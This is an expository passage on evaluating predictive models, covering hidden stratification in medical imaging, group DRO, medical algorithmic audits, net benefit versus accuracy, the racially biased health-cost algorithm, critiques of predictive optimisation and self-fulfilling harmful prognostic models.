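Buolamwini and Gebru could name their groups in advance, but in medical imaging, the group that a model serves worst may have no label. A diagnosis such as lung cancer covers tumours that look different on a scan because they vary in how solid they are and whether they are in the centre of the lung or at its edge. If the cases are labelled only "lung cancer", nobody can compute a separate score for each kind of tumour. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases in the data that can affect a model's performance and what happens to patients.

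Their most worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a condition in which air escapes into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. It was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 conditions. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain.

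The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model had used the drain as a shortcut, since a drain predicts the label very well but is inserted as a result of the diagnosis. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if it is not. The model therefore did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem, and much worse on those who still needed a diagnosis. A hospital could not have detected this gap from the overall AUC alone.

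Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subsets, and tried each of them.

In schema completion, specialists list the subtypes that matter and label them in the test data. The researchers did this for a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The labelling takes time and misses any subtype the specialists did not think to list.

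In error auditing, a specialist looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Auditing takes less labelling, because people label only the subsets that look suspicious, but it depends on someone recognising the pattern. A rare and dangerous subtype may produce too few errors for anyone to notice one.

The third way is to have a program search for the groups. The researchers used clustering, which sorts cases by how similarly the model represents them, and then compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the cases in the cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. The method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where the AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, and the clusters barely separated the subtypes.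 A person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether it is medically meaningful.

Poor performance on a subset is not always dangerous. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the result for joint disease matters much to patients, since the disease is seldom a significant or unexpected finding. The subset was also hard to score fairly, because the original labels marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal.

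### Training for the worst group

Once developers know which groups a model might neglect, they can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model that minimises max(L₁, L₂, …)

Here L₁, L₂ and so on are the average losses within each group. A small group with the highest loss now counts as much as a large one would. Developers need to know the group of each training case, but the finished model does not need it for new cases. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used four groups, one for each combination of bird and background.

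They gave each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeated these steps:

1. Draw a training case from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed of the change.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

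Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. After ten, if the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 98% of the weight. In practice, its loss falls as the model adapts to it, and the weights settle. For simple models, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best achievable worst-group loss. They have no such proof for neural networks.

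The method has a weakness with large networks. If a network fits every training case almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero in every group, and the worst group no longer stands out. The remedy is strong regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it cannot fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this either by penalising large parameter values far more than usual or by stopping training early. They also tried adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n training cases, where C is a constant that they tuned. This gives small groups extra weight, because a model's performance on them tends to drop more between training and new cases. These are their results on new Waterbirds pictures:

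| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual regularisation | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual regularisation | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and adjustment for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

With the usual regularisation, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on two other tasks. In one of these, distinguishing blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A strong regularisation penalty raised it to 86.7%. Under ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, because a network that cannot fit every example loses accuracy on those that contribute least to the average.

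Improving accuracy for the worst group can cause many errors elsewhere. In a final comparison with more tuning, group DRO reached 93.5% average accuracy and 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 97.0% and 63.7% for ordinary training. Among 10,000 pictures in the training proportions, about 117 would show a waterbird on land. If ordinary training does worst on that group, group DRO would avoid at least 32 errors on those pictures, but the total number of errors would rise by 350. That increase might be justified if the 117 were untreated pneumothoraces, but not if all errors did equal harm, so worst-group accuracy alone isn't enough to judge the trade-off.

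A simpler method is to draw training cases equally often from each group, however small. On Waterbirds, this reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group, not far behind group DRO. On a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling reached 64.8% in the worst group, slightly worse than ordinary training at 66.4%. Group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, even though some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues showed that for models such as neural networks, there may be no fixed set of weights that gives the best worst-group result.

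Group DRO had easier conditions in these experiments than it would in most real projects. The data used to tune the Waterbirds models split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the researchers could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. They expected tuning to be harder and noisier without that balance. Their groups also matched the shortcut exactly. In one test on the celebrity photographs, they replaced each person's recorded sex with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, but this was still far above the 37.8% from ordinary training with the same penalty, so rough guesses about the groups can be useful.

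Later methods need fewer group labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, still treats group DRO as the standard form of worst-group training and describes several successors. One, JTT, concentrates on the training cases that are hard for a first model. Another, DFR, retrains only the last layer of a network, and more recent methods learn how much weight to give each case. But the paper finds that all of them typically assume someone can already identify the relevant groups. Hospital records often lack the information to do so, and the categories they do contain, such as age and sex, may not match the cases where a model fails. Developers therefore still need to look for those cases, even with a better training method.

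### The medical algorithmic audit

A randomised trial is the surest way to find out whether a medical system helps patients. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, considers trials too slow and expensive to plausibly cover all the systems already in use or under development. Tests done before deployment therefore have to reveal more than they usually do. Software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms did well in such tests before US clinics widely adopted it in the 1990s and 2000s, but it brought no clinical benefit and may have done harm.

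The medical algorithmic audit is a procedure for finding a system's failures and deciding what to do about them. Developers can carry it out, and so can a hospital that has bought a system and cannot change it. Liu and colleagues adapted it from a general framework for auditing AI, and illustrate it with a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It has five stages:

1. In scoping, the auditors write down what the system is for and what it should achieve. The hip system was meant to find fractures so that patients reached surgery sooner and had fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcome so serious that it must never happen.
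2. In mapping, they trace the path from the patient's arrival to the treatment decision and list what could go wrong at each point. They score each risk and rank them. In the hip audit, severity and frequency each got a score from 1 to 4, where 4 meant possible injury or death, or an error several times a day.
3. In artifact collection, they gather test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model. Companies rarely share a model's code, but being able to submit new cases and see the answers is nearly as useful.
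4. In testing, they look for errors and for patterns in them.
5. In reflection, they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, what to change and when to audit again.

The ranking of risks in the second stage only shows which ones to examine first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for them.

Testing a model group by group starts with examining its errors. Auditors reviewed the hip system's mistakes and noticed that many involved patients with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. They then labelled every such hip in the data and found that the system's error rate was 50% for these patients, compared with 2.5% overall.

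The auditors also compute results for groups chosen in advance. Age and sex are usually on record, but groups specific to the task, such as those defined by the type of scanner or the presence of a chest drain, may need new labels. The number of possible groups is almost unlimited, so auditors use the ranking of risks to decide which ones are worth the work. Liu and colleagues treat a poor result in a subgroup as a possible problem to confirm with more data, because small samples and repeated testing produce false alarms.

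Finally, auditors can deliberately change the inputs to see what makes the system fail. Liu and colleagues cite researchers who did this with a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The position of the patient's shoulders and the left and right markers on the image could both cause errors.

A developer who learns that a model performs poorly on one group can retrain it with more cases from that group, change the decision threshold or narrow the instructions for use. A hospital can have a doctor check the system's answers, or stop using it for certain patients or altogether. It can also set a minimum level of performance in advance and withdraw the system as soon as results fall below it. For the hip system, the auditors recommended monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed thigh bones, and possibly excluding those patients if the problem was confirmed.

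Excluding patients from a system protects them from its errors but also denies them its benefits. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusion could legitimise a two-tier health service in which some groups receive worse care. They also don't settle who should carry out the audits, which require both clinical and technical skills. Medical schools do not teach these skills together, and clinicians trained in both are rare. Liu and colleagues prefer that developers and hospitals do the audits jointly, since developers know how the system works and hospitals see what happens to patients.

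## The case for measuring what the decision needs

Worst-group accuracy, like overall accuracy, counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as one error each. It also takes the recorded outcome as the truth. Some specialists start from the decision instead. They ask how much each kind of error harms the people affected, and whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters for the decision.

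### Proper and improper measures

Accuracy fails a basic test even before anyone weighs the harm from different errors. The test is that no set of predicted probabilities should score better than patients' true probabilities of having a disease. Statisticians call a measure proper if it passes this test on average over many samples. A proper measure is strictly proper if every model with wrong probabilities scores worse, and semi-proper if some of those models can tie with the correct one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the AUC is only semi-proper, because dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged.

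Accuracy at a decision threshold of 10% is improper, meaning that a wrong model can score higher than a correct one. If 100 patients each have a 30% risk, a correct model flags all of them and is right for 30. A wrong model that gives them a 5% risk flags none of them and is right for 70. The same is true for patients whose risk is anywhere between 10% and 50%, so a developer can raise a model's accuracy by making it understate their risk. At a threshold of 50%, this advantage disappears. In the published version of *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues conclude that every classification measure they examined is improper at clinically relevant thresholds, unless the threshold is 50% or equal to the prevalence.

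Van Calster and colleagues showed the size of the problem with a simulation. They created a population in which everyone's true risk was known and about 30% of people had the disease, then drew 2,000 samples of 1,000 people. At a threshold of 10%, the true model had an average accuracy of 41%. They also made ten wrong models by distorting the true probabilities. One of these cut every risk below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushed every higher risk close to 100%. Its accuracy was 74%, the highest of all the models, because it flagged nobody with a true risk between 10% and 50%. A doctor using a 10% threshold would want to treat those people.

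The same thing happened with real patients. When researchers tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women, they found 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted. They recalibrated its probabilities, which didn't change the order of the patients. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, but accuracy at a threshold of 10% fell from 79% to 69%, so a developer who went by accuracy would have undone the correction.

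### Net benefit

A strictly proper measure can show which of two models gives better probabilities, but not whether either is worth using. That depends on how bad each kind of error is, and anyone who has chosen a decision threshold has already made a judgment about that.

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated, and let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected gain from treatment is

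pB − (1 − p)H

Treatment makes sense when this is positive. The threshold t is the probability at which it is zero, so tB = (1 − t)H, and therefore

H/B = t/(1 − t)

A surgeon who chooses the more extensive operation once the risk of cancer reaches 10% is implying that the harm of doing it unnecessarily is one ninth (0.1/0.9) of the benefit of doing it when there is cancer. The surgeon therefore accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive. At a threshold of 50%, the harm and benefit are equal, which is the weighting built into accuracy.

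For n patients, the total gain from using a model is the number of true positives (TP) times B, minus the number of false positives (FP) times H. Dividing by B and by n gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person assessed. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as finding five sick people in every hundred with no false alarms. The formula accounts for missed cases and healthy people left alone through B and H, although it has no separate terms for them. B is the difference between treating a sick person and missing them, and H is the difference between treating a healthy person and leaving them alone.

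At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 without. It left 316 unflagged, 20 of them with a malignant tumour. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.443. To be worth using, it has to beat two policies that need no model. Giving nobody the more extensive operation has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to everyone yields 434 true and 460 false positives, and a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that policy, the model misses 20 cancers but spares 296 women an operation they don't need. At nine to one, sparing those women is worth as much as finding about 33 cancers, so the model's net advantage is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers among the 894 women. A reader couldn't tell from its AUC of 0.91 that the margin was this narrow.

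After recalibration, the model found 13 more cancers and raised 105 more false alarms. Accuracy fell because it counts all errors equally, and the model made 92 more errors overall. Net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444 because, when a missed cancer counts as much as nine false alarms, finding 13 more cancers slightly outweighs raising 105 more false alarms.

The two metrics can also lead a hospital to buy different models. In this invented example, a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and treats anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%.

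| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 90 |
| False positives | 20 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 79% |
| Net benefit | 0.038 | 0.068 |

Model A's net benefit is 0.040 − 0.020/9, or about 0.038, and Model B's is 0.090 − 0.200/9, or about 0.068. Model B finds 50 more ill patients but produces 180 more false positives. That is 3.6 for each extra patient found, and the hospital has said it would accept nine. If the hospital chose by accuracy, it would buy Model A and leave 60 of its 100 ill patients untreated.

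### Whose threshold, and whose benefit

Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from different countries discussed ADNEX, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 false positives per true positive; at 40%, the surgeon accepts 1.5. The right balance may vary with the patient's health and wishes, the health system and the clinician.

The usual response is to calculate net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable person might choose and plot the results as a decision curve. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both policies that need no model at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so surgeons with different thresholds in that range can still agree that it is better than either. The comparison is less simple for the invented models. Suppose each of them returns only a yes or no, so that its true and false positives stay the same whatever threshold the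 hospital chooses.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.039 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.040 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 0.031 | 0.004 | −0.286 |

Model B is better at thresholds below about 22%, and Model A is better above that. If two doctors' thresholds fall on opposite sides of 22%, more data will not settle which model to use. At a threshold of 5%, the hospital would do better to treat everyone than to use Model A, even though Model A is 92% accurate.

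Van Calster and colleagues reject rules such as "the model must find at least 90% of cancers" as a way to avoid arguing about how harmful each kind of error is. Depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model raises, the same rule can require very different thresholds, and so imply very different views of how bad a false alarm is. They also reject the F1 score, which many machine learning researchers prefer to accuracy when an outcome is rare. It combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are ill, but leaves out the healthy people whom the model correctly does not flag. Van Calster and colleagues think the score's supporters confuse how rare a disease is with how much it matters to miss it.

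Net benefit is also an average, so it can hide harm to a group just as accuracy can. Model B misses ten ill patients. If 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority and ten of them are ill, those ten may be the ones it misses. The minority would then get nothing from the model except false alarms, while the overall net benefit stayed at 0.068. An evaluator can calculate net benefit for each group, but this requires enough data on each one, and the harm of an error may also differ between groups. Anyone who objects to trading one person's needless surgery for the discovery of another's cancer will object to net benefit at any threshold.

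Some critics argue that in many decisions people can't agree on what outcomes are worth, or even on which outcome is the true one. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, replies that if nobody can define a ground truth, nobody should evaluate the decisions by any method. The reply is fair, but evaluators still have to check whether they have a ground truth. A surgeon who removes an ovarian tumour can find out whether it was malignant, but in much of medicine, welfare and justice, the recorded outcome is only a proxy for what the decision is about.

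### The health-cost algorithm

Many large US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes that give them extra attention. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one that affects millions of people. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, describes how it works (*How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*). The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. Patients in the 97th percentile and above automatically qualify for the programme, and those from the 55th to the 96th may join if their doctor supports it.

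The score is meant to reflect how much care a patient needs, but the algorithm predicts how much the patient's care will cost. It predicted cost well and was well calibrated in both groups, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with 26% more chronic illnesses on average at the 97th percentile. Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

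Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that the new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

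The accuracy score could not have exposed the fault, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year on each white patient with a certain level of illness and $8,000 on each Black patient who is equally ill. A perfect model of cost predicts these amounts with no error in either group. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it admits all of these white patients and none of the Black patients.

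Accuracy, AUC, calibration and, once a threshold is fixed, net benefit are all calculated from only the predictions and the recorded outcomes. If the recorded outcome is cost, these scores would be the same however ill the patients were. Testing the model at another hospital does not help if that hospital also spends less on Black patients. Splitting the results by race does not help either, because the predictions of cost are correct for each race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they also had records of the patients' illnesses.

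Cost was a plausible target because sicker patients do tend to cost more. The researchers also thought it reasonable on some level, which is part of why they found the problem so worrying. The new target is imperfect too, because a hospital can count only the chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so patients who seldom see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives another example of the same fault. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its algorithm predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. Coston proposes a test for developers to run before deploying a model. They list one or more acceptable stand-ins for what they want to predict, such as a student's later grades, and an outcome that the model must not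 predict, such as the student's race. They then adjust the model's scores to each outcome in turn and compare the losses. The model passes only if its loss is clearly higher for the outcome it must not predict than for every acceptable stand-in. A model for student admissions passed this test for gender but not for race.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is invalid, because there may be too little data to show the difference. Passing it rules out only the forbidden outcome that someone specified. Another method helps developers choose between targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to determine which of three outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) kept this kind of bias lowest. Both methods need data on more than one outcome.

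Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest that developers discuss and document whether a task is suitable for prediction before anyone builds a model.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

Some researchers would presume that one class of tasks is unsuitable until the developer shows otherwise. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls this class predictive optimisation and defines it as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants according to the first-year grades a model predicts for them. It excludes a college that uses a fixed test score, because nothing has been learned from data, and a police force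 that uses predictions to decide which districts to patrol, because it isn't deciding about individuals. ADNEX also seems to fall outside the definition, because it estimates whether a tumour is malignant now.

In one thought experiment, a US state abolishes the minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers whom a model rates as unlikely to have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more licensed teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licences, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Accidents are too rare to train on, so the developers use speeding violations instead, and the model works less well than they had hoped. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, and those who pass think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks.

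Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation, and chose eight consequential ones to study. The eight include COMPAS, the health-cost algorithm and a tool that helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and extra teaching won't change that.
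- Developers often can't measure what they care about. Courts want to prevent crime, but the records contain arrests, which also depend on whom the police choose to watch.
- The people a model assesses differ from those in its training data. The developers of one pre-trial risk tool used 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that now use the tool, violent reoffending is more than ten times rarer than in those data, so courts that follow its thresholds detain too many people.
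- Nobody can predict some social outcomes well. A simple model with two pieces of information about a defendant is nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137.
- When groups have different rates of the outcome, a calibrated model can't give them equal rates of false positives, and adjusting the algorithm does nothing about the reasons for the difference.
- People need to be able to understand and challenge decisions about themselves, but proper explanations and appeals would use up much of the money that the system was meant to save.
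- People change their behaviour to suit the model. A proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life failed partly because it gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys. Those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant.

Wang and colleagues assume only that a system must at least do what its developers promise, so their argument does not rely on any particular theory of what makes power legitimate. Developers generally promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The seven problems arise from steps that every such project has to take. Developers can fix some of them, for example by running experiments to find out whom an intervention helps, but experiments can take years, and these systems were attractive because they were quick and cheap. Wang and colleagues therefore presume that any new system of this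 kind is illegitimate until its developers show otherwise, and they give developers 27 questions to answer. At present, they say, outsiders have to prove harm again and again.

They found evidence for each objection in each of the eight cases, 56 combinations in all, but in many the evidence was only partial or came from a similar system, often because the developers had published so little. They picked the eight cases for their serious consequences and wide use, so the cases can't show how common the problems are among the other 39 examples.

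A lottery could replace prediction in some decisions, for instance by allocating college places among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Broad categories could also replace it, like those the United States used for scarce COVID-19 vaccines. Those categories took some account of risk by putting older people first, but they also rewarded health workers for putting themselves in danger. People could see where they stood in the queue and argue about whether the order was fair. Sometimes a different action makes prediction unnecessary. For example, sending defendants reminders of their court dates reduces the number who fail to appear.

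### Replies

Rules and officials have faults too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge Johnson and Zhang's criticism that officials often write eligibility rules with vague goals, rarely test them and let interest groups add favoured categories. They answer that governments could test their rules, and that a simple formula people can work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning. But such a formula can have many of the same faults. Burgess's parole score was simple arithmetic, so it falls outside their definition of predictive optimisation, but it also used past records to predict what individuals would do and judged them by that prediction. Judges who set bail make the same kind of prediction in their heads. Much of the argument against predictive optimisation therefore applies to any method of basing decisions on predictions of people's behaviour, including a judge's own predictions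 after a court gives up its risk tool.

A second reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and co-authors argue this in a paper separate from their bail study, using the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the weather, so a forecast is enough. Their main real example is hip and knee replacement, which is of little use to patients who die within the year. They estimated that operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

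Wang and colleagues object that this would postpone nearly four operations by mistake for every futile one avoided, and that patients recover at different speeds and value the operation differently. Counting mistakes doesn't settle the matter because, like accuracy, it ignores how much harm each mistake does. If postponing an operation does less than about a quarter of the harm of a futile one, the proposal prevents more harm than it causes, even before counting the benefit to the people who receive the operations instead. The objection about patients' values is harder to answer, because the proposal applies one threshold to everybody.

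Philosophers have questioned whether tools that predict crimes should be judged differently from tools that detect them. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that a blanket distinction between the two is too crude to identify what is morally wrong. It also argues that relying on predictions of people's behaviour does not automatically fail to respect them as agents who can decide for themselves, which is a common complaint about prediction.

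Field evidence addresses only part of the argument. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment in selective college admissions in which reviewers saw one of two model scores for an applicant. Which score they saw did not systematically change their decisions. This somewhat eases the concern that an arbitrary choice between models determines people's futures. But as the paper notes, the result does not address the broader objections of Wang and colleagues or show that the models were appropriate for the task.

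The most practical reply comes from Allegheny County, which also runs the child maltreatment tool. Tenants facing eviction there can apply for rent assistance, but they have to know whom to call, and the county considers applications in the order they arrive. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lists the 100 tenants most likely to need homelessness services within a year, whether or not they have applied. The researchers chose 100 because the county can help that many people each month, and they judged the model by how many of those 100 went on to need the services, not by its accuracy over all tenants.

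| Way of choosing 100 tenants | Number who later needed homelessness services |
|---|---|
| Best model | 20 |
| Most recently homeless first | 15 |
| Longest wait since an eviction order, similar to the current process | 3 |
| At random | 2 |

In a typical group, about 50 people became homeless without having applied for help. The model identified 28% of them, and ranking tenants by how recently they had been homeless identified 23%. So most of the improvement came from contacting people who had not applied and from using one obvious fact about them. Machine learning added the other five percentage points. That is as consistent with Wang and colleagues' point about simple rules as with the case for prediction.

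The system also avoids some of their objections. It offers help and imposes no burden, so the 80 people on the list who would not have needed homelessness services lose nothing by being there, although others may have needed the money more. Baumann, who worked on the project, presents it in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) as an example of what machine learning can do when its designers choose suitable objectives. But the target is still a proxy for homelessness, since some people become homeless without using any services. The tenants at greatest risk are also not necessarily the ones whom a rent payment would keep in their homes, and Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial to find out whether they are.

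## The case for judging models by outcomes after deployment

Whenever people predict an outcome in order to change it, knowing who is at risk doesn't tell them who would benefit from help. A college that predicts which students will drop out can affect who leaves only by acting on the prediction, such as by giving some of those students extra advising hours. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) traces the same path from prediction to decision to outcome in medicine and criminal justice.

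Some specialists regard using a model as an intervention, like giving a drug, and hold that only its effect on people's outcomes can justify it. For them, high scores on new data are not enough, even if the scores are high in every group. Net benefit is not enough either, because it gives every true positive the same benefit, while a treatment may help some sick people a great deal and others not at all. They also argue that a model can harm people and score better as a result.

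### The radiotherapy example

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument using a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding it from the people it helped.

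In this invented example, the centre sees 200 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The centre gave everyone radiotherapy before it had the model.

| | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | Total |
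|---|---|---|---|
| Before: survived | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Before: died | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| After: survived | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| After: died | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The model makes only two different predictions, one for each kind of tumour. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is then the average of sensitivity (the share of survivors who had slow tumours) and specificity (the share of those who died who had fast ones).

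AUC before = ½ × (70/120 + 50/80) = ½ × (0.583 + 0.625) = 0.60

AUC after = ½ × (70/100 + 70/100) = 0.70

Twenty more patients die, all of them people for whom the model predicted poor survival, so their deaths improve its measured performance. Accuracy also rises, from 60% to 70%, because a forecast that patients with slow tumours will live and the others will die is right for 120 of the 200 patients before the change and 140 after it. If the centre monitored either number, it would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

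People usually notice and correct wrong predictions. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens argue that a prediction that makes itself true can go uncorrected, and that this is why such predictions lead to feedback loops.

Doctors use predictions to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might reasonably decide not to offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, and a model might put people who have had stem-cell transplants below that threshold. Once the hospital excludes them, their survival may get worse. If ECMO later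 improves enough to save them, nobody will find out because these patients no longer receive it.

The harm in the radiotherapy example depends on the treatment rule as well as the model. If the centre had used the same predictions to give radiotherapy to the patients with the worst prospects, it would have withdrawn treatment from patients with slow tumours, whose survival does not depend on it. There would still have been 120 survivors, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The AUC after deployment would have stayed at 0.60, which is lower than under the more harmful rule. No test of the model on past records could have distinguished the two rules, because both use the same model.

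### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

To generalise the example, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider people with one recorded feature, x, which is either 0 or 1, such as a slow or a fast tumour. A model gives each group a probability f(x) of some outcome, and a hospital treats the people whose probability is above a threshold. Their result can be written with three quantities for each group:

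- π₀(x) and π₁(x) are the earlier policy and the new one. Each is 1 if the group gets the treatment and 0 if it does not.
- e(x) is the effect of treatment, meaning the share of the group that would have the outcome with treatment minus the share that would have it without.
- μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the shares of the group that have the outcome under the earlier policy and under the new one.

A group's outcomes change only if its treatment changes and the treatment has an effect:

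μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = (π₁(x) − π₀(x)) × e(x)

For patients with fast tumours, this is (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.2, a fall of 20 percentage points in survival.

A model and its threshold are self-fulfilling if the model's AUC is at least as high under the new policy as under the earlier one. The pair is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy. For a good outcome such as survival, that means μ₁(x) < μ₀(x), and the inequality is reversed for a bad outcome such as a heart attack.

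The result rests on three main assumptions: the earlier policy ignored the feature and treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats one group and not the other, and deployment does not change the share of people in each group. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one group, and the other group's outcomes stay the same. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens in the direction the model predicted, and falls if it narrows.

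If the treatment never lowers the chance of the outcome, so that e(x) is zero or positive in both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling. If the hospital used to treat everyone, it now withdraws treatment from the group with the lower prediction, and that group's rate falls or stays the same. If it used to treat no one, it now treats the group with the higher prediction, and that group's rate rises or stays the same. Either way, the gap can't shrink. By the same reasoning, if treatment lowers the chance of the outcome in both groups, the gap always narrows and the model is never self-fulfilling.

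A policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping them or gives them one that hurts them. The main theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues is that a model can be both harmful in this sense and self-fulfilling, as the radiotherapy model is. Whether a model is harmful or self-fulfilling does not depend on how well it scored on past data, so even an excellent result in external validation does not guarantee that the model will do no harm.

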